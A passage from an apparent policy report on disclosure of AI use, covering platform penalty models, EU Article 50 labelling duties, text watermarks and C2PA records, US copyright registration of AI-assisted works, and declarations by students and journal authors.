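Compared with no rule, the rule with a penalty of 0.11 raises the platform's revenue by about 5% and lowers creators' total profit by about 11%. The platform gains because it doesn't pay the creators' production costs. Without the rule, many creators switch to AI to save money even though their viewers value the result less than human work, and the platform's share of revenue shrinks.

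### Why the best penalty can fall to zero

The platform's best penalty changes as AI work gets better. With the other numbers as before, it rises to about 0.31 when v reaches 1.3, stays there until v passes about 1.88, and then drops to zero.

Suppose v is 2 and a creator's audience values labelled AI work at half its quality (f = 0.5). A human-made item and a declared AI item are then each worth 1 to viewers. A hidden AI item is worth 2 if it escapes detection and 0.8 if it doesn't, for an average of 1.28. The platform takes a share of whatever the item earns, so it loses money if a penalty pushes this creator into declaring AI use or making human work. It would gain from deterring AI use only among creators with an f below about 0.21, and a penalty harsh enough to return them to human work would push many others into declaring. The platform therefore does best with no penalty, in which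 case nobody makes human work and 77% of creators hide their AI use.

By that point, the platform would rather not have the rule. In this example, the platform earns more by requiring declarations only when v is between about 0.64 and 1.36. Below that range nobody uses AI, and above it the labels put viewers off work they would otherwise have enjoyed.

### How well the assumptions hold

The zero penalty is based on the assumption that the platform cares only about its share of revenue. In the model, a viewer's wish to know whether a video is real counts only if it affects the video's earnings, and harm to a person whom a fake video shows committing a crime doesn't count. A platform that has to satisfy lawmakers or advertisers may keep a penalty that loses it money. YouTube's leniency towards occasional concealment matches the model's prediction for a platform with good AI work, but it could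 also come from distrust of its own detector.

The model also treats the detector's accuracy as fixed, but Deezer's experience suggests that it can fall, because people who want to hide AI use can pick a generator that the detector doesn't recognise. A detector that is right 90% of the time on ordinary uploads may do much worse on uploads from people trying to evade it. If they can bring its accuracy down to 0.6, the 26% who hide AI use in the example would do so again. The platform has little reason to invest in a better detector. In the model, under a disclosure rule with the most profitable penalty, greater accuracy never raises the platform's profit, and it lowers that profit once AI work is good enough.

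Wu and colleagues assume that creators can correct every false accusation on appeal without any time or trouble, which matters most for honest creators. A detector with an accuracy of 0.6 wrongly flags 40% of human work. If each appeal took time and trouble equivalent to 0.1 in payoff, the expected payoff from human work would fall from 0.2 to 0.16, and the penalty of 0.11 would no longer prevent hiding. About 12% of creators would then hide AI use, all of whom would have made human work if appeals took no time or trouble.

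YouTube lets most uploaders remove a detector's label with a single answer. This makes appeals easy for uploaders whom the software wrongly flagged, but equally easy for those who lied the first time. Requiring proof would stop some of the liars, but it would also leave honest creators stuck with incorrect labels, because they usually have no proof to give.

Viewers in the model draw no conclusions from a missing label. With a detection accuracy of 0.6 and no penalty, about 17% of the items without a label are AI work that escaped detection, but viewers value all of them without suspecting this. The assumption is more realistic than it may seem, because recipients of everyday messages had little suspicion of AI when nobody mentioned it.

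The model fits Steam's figures less well. If there is no penalty and detection is 60% accurate, better AI can never raise the declared share in the model above 23%, because f₂ no longer depends on v. The declared share on Steam has reached half. Players may have grown more tolerant, or developers may fear Valve's review more than its guide warrants. Some developers may also prefer to tell the truth, a motive the model leaves out.

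### The labelling duties in EU law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, relies less on the person who uploads the work. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers (companies that develop AI systems or market them under their own name) must ensure that the text, images, audio and video their systems generate carry a mark that software can read. Deployers (people and organisations that use AI professionally) must label certain kinds of content in a way people can see or hear, and can't rely on the provider's mark to meet this requirement.

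Deployers must label deepfakes, which the law defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Clearly artistic or satirical works need only a disclosure that does not spoil them. Deployers must also label AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters such as politics or health, unless a person has reviewed it or an editor controls its publication. Someone with relevant knowledge must review the substance, so a spell-check does not count. Readers cannot see whether this review took place, so publishers judge their own exemption, and in that respect Article 50 is still a self-disclosure rule.

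Article 50 exempts private use. Someone who posts a deepfake on social media for fun has no duty under it, but someone who regularly earns money from such videos does.

Providers of systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking, so the duty now covers older systems too. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). National authorities handle most enforcement.

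### Watermarks and provenance records

A provider's mark can replace a creator's declaration because software adds it when the work is made, before the user decides whether to disclose the use of AI. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes one method for text. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well, so a random number settles the choice. With a watermark, that number is computed from a secret key and the previous few words. Anyone with the key can later check whether the word choices in a text match those the key would have produced.

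As a simplified example, suppose each choice is between two equally good words. A person writing without the key would match it about half the time. The chance of matching five choices in a row is 1 in 32, so five matches prove little, but the chance of matching 20 is about one in a million. Longer texts therefore give much stronger evidence.

Anthropic adds signed metadata to images and other files to record that Claude made or processed them. This provenance record follows an open standard called C2PA, which YouTube also reads. If an uploader answers no but the file carries a C2PA record, YouTube can label the video anyway, and the uploader can't remove the label.

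Both methods miss a good deal of AI work. A text watermark is weak in short or factual passages, where the model has few possible wordings to choose from, and a complete rewrite removes it. Anthropic's key also detects only Claude's text, so a reader would need to check each provider's watermark separately. A provenance record is stored alongside the image, so a screenshot doesn't capture it. Partly for such reasons, the EU's voluntary code of practice generally calls for providers to use several layers of marking, as Faegre Drinker (2026) explains. People who want to hide AI use can still use a system whose maker adds no marks.

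Watermarks can also reveal more than a declaration rule would require. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Light proofreading may change too few words to be detected, but a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chose every word. A press officer who writes a statement alone and has Claude translate it could therefore have it test as AI text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises this problem. If readers take the watermark as an admission that AI wrote the statement, the officer suffers a disclosure penalty for work that many people would call human.

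Ordinary viewers also won't see a machine-readable mark unless somebody displays it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who expects AI providers to need the platforms' help with this. He also points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that AI made something. A platform that earns money from engagement then has a reason not to display the mark.

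A missing mark does not show that a person made the work, so writers who used no AI still cannot prove it. Photographers are better able to, because camera makers also use C2PA and a photograph can carry a signed record of the camera that took it. If enough photographers attached such records, viewers could come to distrust pictures without one, and unravelling could begin.

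## Copyright registration in the United States

An author who declares AI use to the U.S. Copyright Office gives up part of a copyright claim, because American copyright protects only what a human created, whereas creators who declare it on YouTube or Steam risk losing viewers or customers.

Copyright begins as soon as an author writes a story or paints a picture, even without registration, but registration makes it easier to enforce. Lauriat and Brauneis (2026), in *Cancelling Copyrights*, explain that the owner of an American work has to register it before suing anyone for copying it. An owner who registers before the copying starts, or within three months of publication, can also claim legal fees and statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of actual loss. If the owner registers within five years of publication, the court presumes that the copyright is valid and that the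 facts on the certificate are true unless the other side proves otherwise.

The Office's examiners look at each application alongside a copy of the work, but they don't normally investigate whether the applicant has told the truth. They can see whether a picture shows some creativity and whether the name on it matches the form, but not who or what made it. They may question a claim that conflicts with something they or the public already know, though Lauriat and Brauneis expect this to be very rare. In *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (2026), a statement to a Senate subcommittee, the head of the Office puts its full-time staff at about 450. The Office receives roughly half a million applications a year, more than 1,000 for each employee, and many employees have other duties.

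In 2018, an applicant tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named a program, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The applicant stated openly that no person had made the picture, and the Copyright Office refused to register it for that reason. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision in 2026. Most applicants who use AI combine its output with their own work, and they can usually register the part they made.

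### What applicants have to declare

In March 2023, the U.S. Copyright Office (2023) published guidance that gives applicants "a duty to disclose" AI-generated content in a work they want to register. The guidance compares a prompt, the instruction a user types, to a client's instructions to a commissioned artist, because the user chooses what to depict but the machine determines how it is depicted. On this view, users do not own the copyright in the output. They can own the copyright in text they wrote themselves, in a creative arrangement of AI material, and in changes to that material that are creative enough in their own right.

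The applicant describes the human contribution in the form's "Author Created" field and lists the AI material under "Material Excluded". A few words such as "artwork generated by artificial intelligence" are enough. This disclaimer takes the AI material out of the registration and goes on the public record. Applicants who don't know how to fill in the form may state only that the work contains AI material, and an examiner will contact them.

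Applicants only have to disclaim AI content that is more than trivial. In a June 2023 webinar, *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, U.S. Copyright Office staff suggested testing this by asking whether the AI material would qualify for copyright on its own if a person had made it, and they applied the test to hypothetical cases.

| Use of AI | Declare it? |
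|---|---|
| A novelist gets names, plot ideas and sample dialogue from AI but writes the whole book herself | No |
| A children's author gets stuck six or seven times and has AI write two rhyming lines | Yes |
| A publisher uses AI to correct spelling and generate a table of contents | No |
| Television producers use AI to blur faces and number plates | No |
| A film director uses AI to recreate the New York skyline and make some special effects | Yes |

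Because the test applies only to what remains in the finished work, an author can rely heavily on AI for planning and have nothing to declare. The test is harder to apply to sentences that an author took from AI and partly rewrote. When someone in the audience asked for an exact threshold, Robert Kasunic, the Office's director of registration policy, said there was no numerical rule for words, pixels or musical notes. Perlmutter told the senators that more guidance on disclaimers would follow later in 2026.

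Applicants can sometimes avoid the question of AI use by registering the human-made part first. If a Japanese writer has AI translate her memoir into English, she can register the Japanese text and leave the translation out. Anyone who copies the translation also infringes the original, so she can still sue.

The guidance also applies to people who had already registered works without mentioning AI. They are supposed to file a supplementary registration, a correction that appears beside the original in the public record, or they "risk losing the benefits of the registration". In the webinar, however, the staff said that the Office did not require corrections for works submitted before 16 March 2023 and would not generally reopen old registrations. *When Registering Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material, It Pays to Be Truthful* (Chauvet and Mottahed, 2025), an article by two copyright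 lawyers, still describes the duty as retroactive. An owner who plans to sue has good reason to correct the record first, but other owners gain little from filing the form and paying the fee.

### Sanctions for leaving it out

If Copyright Office staff learn that an applicant omitted essential information, they can cancel the registration after writing to the owner, who has 30 days to reply. They rarely hear about such omissions, because outsiders have no formal way to report a false registration. Under the leading appeals court decision, judges cannot order the Office to cancel a registration. They can order the owner to request cancellation, but Lauriat and Brauneis found that the registration often stays in the catalogue anyway. The winner of the lawsuit has little reason to spend more money enforcing the order.

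Lauriat and Brauneis obtained the records of every cancellation from January 1978 to June 2021 and sorted them by the reason given. The Copyright Office cancelled 52,008 registrations, or about one in 450 of the about 23 million it made over roughly the same period.

| Reason for cancellation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published work registered as unpublished, or the reverse | 25,172 | 48.4% |
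| Non-payment | 18,523 | 35.6% |
| Wrong class of work | 3,391 | 6.5% |
| Nothing in the work that copyright can protect | 539 | 1.0% |
| Wrong owner | 422 | 0.8% |
| Essential information missing or questionable | 260 | 0.5% |
| Wrong author | 52 | 0.1% |
| Other or unknown | 3,649 | 7.0% |

Nine in ten cancellations were for unpaid fees or for mistakes about publication or the class of work, and owners who made these mistakes almost always got a corrected registration. The reasons closest to undisclosed AI use are the lack of anything copyrightable, missing or questionable information, and a wrong author. Together they led to 851 cancellations in 43 years, or about one for every 27,000 registrations. The records end before AI image generators came into wide use, so they indicate only how seldom the Office reopens questions of authorship.

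The owner can also lose the benefit of the registration in court. Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. 411(b)), two conditions must be met: the applicant knew that the information was inaccurate, and the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, would likely have refused the application if the Register had known this too. The court must ask the Register about the second condition.

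The Supreme Court made the first condition harder to prove in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022) by holding that section 411(b) excuses honest mistakes about the law as well as the facts. As Chauvet and Mottahed note, the applicant must have had "actual, subjective" knowledge of the error. An artist who sincerely believed that hundreds of careful prompts made the image a human work could probably keep a registration that didn't mention AI. According to the staff in the webinar, a court would also consider whether the applicant had been wilfully blind to the duty, and would probably not treat an omission from before the guidance as knowing. In their view, even if the registration survives, the owner can't use it to sue over the undisclosed AI material.

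When a work is partly human-made, its owner could dispute the second condition by arguing that the Register would have accepted a narrower claim instead of refusing registration. But the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), a federal case from New Mexico in which the judge invalidated a registration because the owner had knowingly failed to exclude material that someone else had created. The Office treats AI output like another person's work, so a judge could apply the same reasoning to it.

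Knowingly making a false statement about an important fact in an application is also a crime under section 506(e), but the fine cannot exceed $2,500. Lauriat and Brauneis cite research that found only two prosecutions between 1999 and 2002. Under the 1909 law, an offender could also forfeit the copyright, but Congress dropped that penalty in 1976.

### *Zarya of the Dawn* and *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*

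The Copyright Office registered the first issue of Kristina Kashtanova's graphic novel *Zarya of the Dawn* on 15 September 2022. Kashtanova had made the pictures with Midjourney, an AI image generator, but the application did not mention this, and the Office accepted that a human had created the whole work. It learned about the AI when Kashtanova announced the registration on social media. Kashtanova received notice on 28 October that the Office might cancel the registration, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Pilot Public Records System Mistakenly Reflects Cancellation of Registration* (2023). The Office asked for evidence of "substantial human involvement".

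Kashtanova's lawyer argued that the hundreds or thousands of prompts Kashtanova had entered by trial and error were creative enough. In February 2023, the Copyright Office decided that Kashtanova had written the text and arranged the words and pictures on the page, but was not the author of the individual pictures. It cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one covering the "text" and the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the text and AI artwork, as quoted in Knowing Machines' *Registration of “Zarya of the Dawn”*. The Office also accepted that Kashtanova's own edits to particular images could count as human authorship.

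Six days after that first registration, Jason Allen applied to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image that had won an art prize at a state fair. He listed himself as sole author and did not mention AI. But the image had attracted national press coverage, so the examiner knew he had used Midjourney and asked how. Allen refused to hand over his prompts but said he had entered at least 624 of them, chosen one image, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

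The examiner agreed that Allen had "added new creative authorship" and offered to consider registering his changes if he disclaimed the Midjourney image. Allen declined, and the Office refused the application. It upheld the refusal after each of his two requests for reconsideration.

The Office maintains that Allen could probably have registered the work with a brief disclaimer. But he would then have owned only the retouching, because the figures, poses, composition and lighting in his final image are nearly identical to those in the Midjourney image. Others could have copied almost everything people admired in the picture. The registration would therefore have been worth much less to him than the new one was to Kashtanova, who kept the rights to the story and page layout.

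Neither case is good evidence of deliberate concealment. Both artists applied before the Office published its guidance, and Kashtanova openly celebrated having registered AI art. The Office found out about the AI use because both works became famous, which few registered works do.

Allen sued the Office in federal court in Colorado in 2024. On 25 August 2025, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, he asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. He compared his use of AI to a photographer's use of a camera. On 16 January 2026, the Office asked for a ruling in its own favour. Law360's list of news about the case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, showed no decision as of June. The Office argues that if Allen wins, the judge can only send the application back to the Office to reconsider.

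Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) reports a newer lawsuit, *Suryast v. Perlmutter*, filed in California on 8 May 2026. The applicant, Sahni, had photographed a sunset and told AI software to redraw it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result because the software had generated its expressive elements. Sahni has a stronger argument than Allen in one respect, because the image began as his own photograph. If either man wins, artists who use AI in a similar way may have less to disclaim.

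### How many applicants declare AI material

In June 2023, the Office knew of fewer than 100 claims for works with AI-generated content. By January 2025, it had registered hundreds of such works. *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (Schliep, 2026) reported more than 6,000 registrations on 21 April 2026. On 12 May, Perlmutter told the senators that the Office had registered more than 7,000 claims with disclaimed AI material.

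The Office receives half a million applications a year, so it received about 1.6 million between the guidance and Perlmutter's testimony. The 7,000 are less than half a percent of that total. More than 6,000 of them came after January 2025, which is about 0.9% of the applications in those 16 months. On Steam, by comparison, about half of new games now carry an AI declaration.

Most of the difference could have causes other than applicants hiding their AI use. Many registered works contain no AI material, and others contain too little to declare. Authors who used AI only for ideas have nothing to disclaim, and neither do those who registered their own part first. People who make pictures entirely with AI may not apply, since the Office would refuse an honest application, and refused applications don't appear among the 7,000.

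The count may leave out some applicants who followed the rules. In the webinar, staff explained that an author with AI illustrations could tick "2D artwork" under excluded material or write "all artwork in the deposit". Neither answer mentions AI, and an author who reused an old drawing would tick the same box. Other applicants left AI off that part of the form but named the program in the title or acknowledgements, so they were probably not trying to hide it.

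Nobody publishes a record of how authors made the works they register, whereas prosthesis makers published their payments to physicians. To estimate how often authors conceal AI use, researchers would have to examine authors' drafts and prompts for a sample of registered works, and authors with something to hide would be the least likely to cooperate.

### Which authors have reason to fear a lawsuit

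An author who disclaims AI illustrations tells the public that anyone may copy them. The author gives up no legal right, because copyright never covered the illustrations, but does lose the practical value of a certificate without a disclaimer. Even when such a certificate is wrong, a publisher may pay for rights that the author appears to own, or a website may take down a copy without asking how the author made the picture. That value is D in the condition for concealment, and the author who disclaims loses it on the day of registration.

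An author who doesn't disclose AI use may never be challenged. The first person with both a strong motive to investigate and the power to demand the author's files is usually an opponent in a lawsuit, perhaps years later, and the author generally decides whether to sue. An author with a false registration can send demands for payment and drop any that recipients contest. A recipient could ask a court to declare the copyright invalid, but paying or removing the picture may be cheaper.

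Suppose an author writes a book and illustrates it with AI, and that claiming the pictures is worth 5 units outside court. In a lawsuit, the claim is worth another 20 if the AI use stays hidden, but the author loses 60 if the opponent proves that the author knowingly hid it. The registration then no longer counts, even for the text, and a new one would come too late for statutory damages or legal fees over copying that has already begun. If the opponent succeeds half the time, the author loses an average of 20 in a lawsuit (0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −20). Concealment is still the better choice unless the chance of a lawsuit is above 25%.

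For most works, the chance is far below that. Kasunic said in the webinar that the Office examines more claims every day than the federal courts review in a year. If its staff work about 250 days a year, the courts review fewer than one claim for every 250 the Office examines, or under 0.4%. At a rate of 0.4%, the author in the example gains 4.92 by saying nothing.

The incentive to disclose AI use varies widely between works. A successful novelist who used AI for a few paragraphs has strong reasons to disclose it, because the disclaimer gives up very little protection and concealing those paragraphs could jeopardize damages for copying the whole novel. A film studio is in a similar position if it expects to sue people who copy its films, especially since many employees will know where it used AI. For such owners, a disclaimer also removes an argument that a defendant could use in court.

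The threat of losing a registration is much weaker for someone who sells hundreds of cheap AI pictures, none of them worth a lawsuit. If the pictures contain no human work, an honest application would be refused, so a seller who lies risks only a registration they could not otherwise have obtained, legal costs, and a fine that prosecutors hardly ever seek. Section 411(b) therefore deters people with a valuable human contribution to protect more than it deters people whose claim is entirely false.

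Lauriat and Brauneis propose that the Office let anyone notify it of possible grounds for cancellation. The Office could do this by issuing new regulations, and challengers would not need to sue. The change would help most when an author has mentioned the AI use publicly, as Kashtanova did. A rival who only suspects that a picture came from Midjourney would still need evidence, which the author usually holds.

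## Students' declarations of AI use

Students, like authors, usually have the only record of how they made their work, but a teacher who doubts a student's account can call the student in to ask about it. Universities that have responded to AI now routinely ask for a declaration with each piece of coursework, according to *The Perfect Storm*, a report by QAA, the agency that reviews standards in UK higher education.

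King's College London's *Approaches to assessment in the age of AI* asks students to declare either that AI generated no part of the work or that it contributed within the limits set for the assignment. Students who choose the second statement list the tools and what they used them for. Those who used software only to check their spelling and grammar can choose the first. King's promises that permitted use will not directly affect the grade.

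On Leeds University Business School's *Assessed Coursework Coversheet* (2025), students give a single yes-or-no answer covering collusion, recycled essays and AI text they have not indicated, with a warning that a discrepancy could lead to a malpractice procedure. They also confirm that they followed the red, amber or green AI category for the assignment. The coversheet has no space to describe legitimate AI use, so students have to do that in the work itself. Other universities want more detail. The University of Toronto, for example, asks for an appendix of prompts and outputs, according to *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026), a study of university policies.

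A marker who suspects undeclared or excessive AI use can start an inquiry. Under *King’s guidance on generative AI for teaching, assessment and feedback*, academics may first call the student to a meeting and ask them to explain the work and how they produced it. The academics refer the case to an independent misconduct committee only if they think it more likely than not that the student used AI inappropriately.

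### How many students declare

Chahna Gonsalves, a senior lecturer at King's Business School, found in a 2024 study there that 74% of students did not make a compulsory declaration of AI use. Accounts of the study differ on what the 74% refers to. Kohli's *Disclosure or Disarray?* describes it as the share of AI users who did not declare their use, while *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* describes it as the share of all students who left the declaration on the coversheet incomplete. Trinka, which sells software that records how students write, gives the figure as "up to" 74% in *Why students don’t disclose AI usage (and how faculty can address it)* and adds that students routinely filled in the rest of the form.

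If the 74% refers to all students, it includes some who had no AI use to declare. Suppose that 53 in every 100 students had used AI, the national figure for assessed work in a 2024 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank. If all 26 students who completed the form declared AI use, the other 27 users, about half, did not. If none of the 26 declared it, all 53 users failed to declare. The true number could be below 27, because the survey covered assessed work in general and fewer students would have used AI on any one assignment.

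Gonsalves's students gave four reasons for leaving the declaration blank: fear of academic consequences, unclear rules, uneven enforcement between courses, and the behaviour of other students. Loughborough University's *Disclosure Will Fail If AI Use Feels Like Confession* (2026) points out that students may also forget. Forgetfulness is a weak explanation for a blank declaration on an otherwise complete form, but it may explain why students leave out particular uses of AI.

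Some students declare AI use only when asked a second time. Hoang, Schulte and Horozoglu (2025), in *AI Use in Assessment in Management Courses*, report that 17% of 219 students on an operations management course at the London School of Economics at first declared AI use. When the teacher asked again, 55 students changed their answer from no to yes, which raised the share to 42%. At least 60% of the users had therefore not declared their use at first. Some of the 55 may have been hiding it, but others may not have thought of their software as AI. ChatGPT and the writing assistant Grammarly were the most common tools, and some students listed a program that formats references.

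How many students should declare AI use depends on how the form defines it. HEPI's newest survey, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025 and found that 94% had used generative AI for assessed work. Most had used it to explain concepts (61%), and about half to summarise articles. A quarter had edited AI text and put it into their work, and 12% had included AI text directly, up from 3% two years earlier. Nearly all students should therefore declare something if a form covers every kind of help, but most may have nothing to declare if it covers only AI text in the finished work.

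Nobody has a firm count of AI users to compare with the declarations. *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a survey of more than 6,000 students in which almost a third said they did not use AI in their studies at all. Students may also under-report their use in anonymous surveys. The Hechinger Report describes one at the University of Chicago in which 60% of 338 undergraduates said they used AI, but 90% believed that the average student did.

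### Whether declaring leads to accusations

Matthew Vetter and four colleagues compared accusations against undergraduates at several institutions. Students who disclosed AI use were more likely to face an accusation than those who hid it, according to the University of Economics – Varna's commentary on the study, *The Hidden Cost of Disclosure* (2025), which concludes that current policies punish honesty. The commentary also cites HEPI's 2025 survey, in which 53% of students said fear of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI, but that survey question didn't cover disclosure. In the newest survey the figure is 42%.

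If students who disclose AI use are accused more often, the cause may be their heavier use rather than the disclosure. Suppose that teachers ignore declarations and accuse 20% of heavy AI users and 5% of light users. If 60 of 100 heavy users and 20 of 100 light users disclose, the 80 who disclose face 13 accusations (16%) and the other 120 face 12 (10%). The rates differ only because heavy users disclose more often.

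Interviews in *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use* (2026) suggest that students who disclose may be the lighter users of AI. One student would admit to using it for grammar or organising ideas but would hesitate if it had contributed more to the writing. If most students behave like this, simply comparing those who disclose with those who don't understates the harm of disclosure. Timing matters too, because some students may start to disclose only after an accusation.

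Researchers could separate these explanations by giving markers identical essays and randomly varying whether each carries a declaration. Schilke and Reimann's experiments on trust make it plausible that the declaration itself would lower marks somewhat. Times Higher Education's *Academics ‘marking students down’ when they suspect AI use* reports that some markers also do this on suspicion alone. On the LSE course, however, the grades of students who declared AI use did not differ significantly from those of the rest. This is somewhat reassuring about marks, though AI could have improved the work by about as much as markers took off for its use.

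### Detector errors and the student's choice

Even a very accurate detector will flag some innocent students, because universities mark so much work. *Accused* (2023), a study of students accused of using ChatGPT, gives the example of a university with 20,000 students who each take four courses with five assignments. That makes 400,000 pieces of work, and an error rate that seems negligible still produces 80 false accusations a year, which implies a rate of one in 5,000. If students wrote all the work themselves, a detector that wrongly flagged one piece in 100 would flag 4,000. *The Perfect Storm* cites institutional tests that found high rates of false positives. King's warns its staff that detectors are more likely to flag people who are not native speakers of English.

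Teachers also miss most AI work. Researchers at the University of Reading submitted ChatGPT's answers in five undergraduate modules, and 94% of the answers went undetected. On average, the AI answers scored half a grade higher than real students' work.

Students who used no AI can do little about the risk of a false accusation, because ticking the box for no AI doesn't prove they used none. Some change how they write instead. One student told HEPI about the "anxiety of avoiding certain words in essays", and participants in QAA's focus groups knew people who added deliberate mistakes to make their writing appear human.

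Students who used AI within the rules face a harder choice. If a detector is equally likely to flag their work whether or not they declare, the choice depends on how the marker reads the declaration. The marker may accept it as the explanation for a flagged passage, or may take it as confirmation of AI use and suspect that the student used more than they admitted. One interviewee expected a teacher to "check your assignment more carefully" after a declaration.

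In the earlier worked example, a student who loses 10 by declaring AI use and expects to lose 12 by hiding it should declare. If declaring also raises the chance of a misconduct case by five percentage points, and the student would lose 60 in such a case, the expected loss from declaring rises to 13 and the student is better off hiding the use. If declaring instead lowered the chance of a case, the expected loss from declaring would fall.

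Few students face a formal case. In 2024/25 King's investigated 32 students for AI-related reasons, disciplined 17 and expelled five, according to the student newspaper Roar News. Even if King's had only 20,000 students, and 12% put AI text directly into assessed work as in HEPI's sample, that would be 2,400 students, or 75 for each investigation, though some would have had permission. At those odds, a student does better by hiding AI use unless being caught is at least 75 times as bad as declaring it. Expulsion may well be that much worse than losing a few marks, but most students investigated were not expelled.

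Students may think the risk is much higher than this. Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’* suggests that most do not expect to go undetected. In another poll, three-quarters of UK students who used AI felt stressed that a detector would wrongly flag their work (Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026)). It is unclear whether this fear encourages honesty, since it makes both hiding and declaring AI use seem dangerous.

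### The case for dropping declarations

Webb-Davies argues in *Proof or it didn’t happen* that declarations combined with detection "can only catch honest students or incompetent AI users". Gonsalves has also come to doubt that declarations protect academic integrity. She told Kohli that universities cannot verify what students declare and that students have no compelling reason to be truthful. She would rather tell students exactly how much AI each task allows.

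Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026), based on focus groups and a survey of 1,055 UK students, reaches a similar conclusion from students' accounts. One postgraduate had to sign a statement that they had not used AI, even though one of their tutors had encouraged it, and concluded that "you guys want us to lie to you". A languages student avoided AI partly because declaring it might affect their mark. Almog measured the same kind of avoidance among freelancers. Wonkhe also claims that declarations catch none of the heaviest users, but it does not measure this and elsewhere says only that heavy users are "presumably" the least likely to declare honestly.

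Jeannie Marie Paterson of the University of Melbourne defends declarations as a teaching device because they prompt students to think about how they work, somewhat discourage overuse and give lecturers an idea of what students are doing. She argues that a declaration should not be the only basis for a penalty, because students who hid their AI use would then have an advantage over those who admitted it. But if declaring AI use gave students complete immunity, they could ignore a ban and escape punishment by admitting it. Supporters can also argue that a declaration protects students who keep to the rules, because it is dated evidence that they did not hide anything.

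Any protection a declaration gives students depends on the marker accepting that permitted use is legitimate. The objections to declarations are strongest where a university relies on them to enforce a ban, because students who used AI can't answer honestly without admitting they broke the rules. The objections are weaker where AI is allowed and the teacher wants to know how students used it, since even incomplete answers can help the teacher improve the next assignment.

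### Changing the assignment instead

Teachers who openly allow AI report better results. At the University of Cape Town, every student on one course completed a declaration form, and only a handful seemed dishonest. Times Higher Education's *‘Don’t be sorry, just declare it’* describes a course that allowed AI if students declared it. The teacher reports that the 214 students who took it over two years responded well. *Wording Matters* (2026) reports on interviews with 20 students. Those whose teachers accepted AI said that acknowledging it was routine, while some hid their use when they thought it might affect their grades.

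Falconer's *Student use of large language model artificial intelligence* describes a history of mathematics course at the University of St Andrews that allowed AI in essays but required students to write two paragraphs on how they had used it. The course does not show that permission makes students more honest, because the teachers had no comparison group and could not easily recognise a plausible lie. The form of the declaration may also matter, because students are less likely to skip a separate document than one box on a coversheet, and having to explain their use makes a careless answer harder.

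Some universities ask for drafts, prompt histories or other records of the writing process. These help students remember what they did and give falsely accused students evidence to support a denial. But a student can leave their use of a second chatbot out of the record, and an article in Times Higher Education argues that long lists of prompts do little to demonstrate good judgement. Students told QAA that process-based assessment sometimes felt like a check for cheating, while staff feared having to read 70 pages of evidence for an assignment.

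Supervised exams make declarations unnecessary, because the teacher controls which tools students can use. They suit some subjects better than others, and students in Wonkhe's focus groups described closed-book exams as tests of memory. Teachers can check students' understanding without banning AI by talking to them about their finished coursework. Students who expected to explain their work in person said they used AI to test themselves and check their reasoning, but they described using it on autopilot when they didn't expect to. These self-reports are evidence that such conversations change how students use AI, but not that they make declarations more truthful.

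Some students found an interview-style assessment distressing, and one felt it had not reflected what they knew because they expressed themselves better on paper. Interviewing 200 students for 15 minutes each would also take one teacher 50 hours, before any marking.

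## Scientific papers and peer review

Unlike teachers, journal editors rarely meet the people whose work they judge, so they depend mostly on what authors tell them about AI.

### What authors have to declare

Most journals allow AI and ask authors to declare it. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* reports that 96 of 100 neurology journals required a declaration and 93 allowed AI-assisted writing. Ninety-seven explicitly barred AI tools from being authors, usually because software can't take responsibility for mistakes.

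Disclosure rules vary in detail from journal to journal. *Bibliometric Analysis of Publisher and Journal Instructions to Authors on Generative-AI* (2023) found some instructions that discourage AI but tell authors who use it anyway to report it in the methods section, the acknowledgments and the cover letter. *Cancer Cell* asked for a separate declaration about the writing process, and exempted basic grammar and spelling checkers. For meeting abstracts, the American Association for Cancer Research focuses mainly on new text. Its *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025) require a sentence at the end of the abstract disclosing any text that AI produced.

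Exemptions for copyediting are easy to apply to a spellchecker but harder to apply when an author asks a chatbot to improve the English, because the chatbot may rewrite every sentence.

Some editors want detailed declarations. One policy described in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), an account of an editors' panel, requires authors to state the tool, version, developer, date, purpose and affected content. It also bans AI for drafting opinion articles and letters. In August 2026 the JAMA Network, which publishes the American Medical Association's journals, banned four kinds of AI use, according to Journal Metrics. Like students under a ban, authors who have already used AI in one of these ways can't declare it without admitting a breach.

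A few journals have taken the opposite approach. *Editorial policies of Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions* explains that the journal doubts the value of compulsory declarations because editors can't reliably detect AI text, and because authors mix it with their own until nobody can separate the two.

### 76 declarations in 75,172 papers

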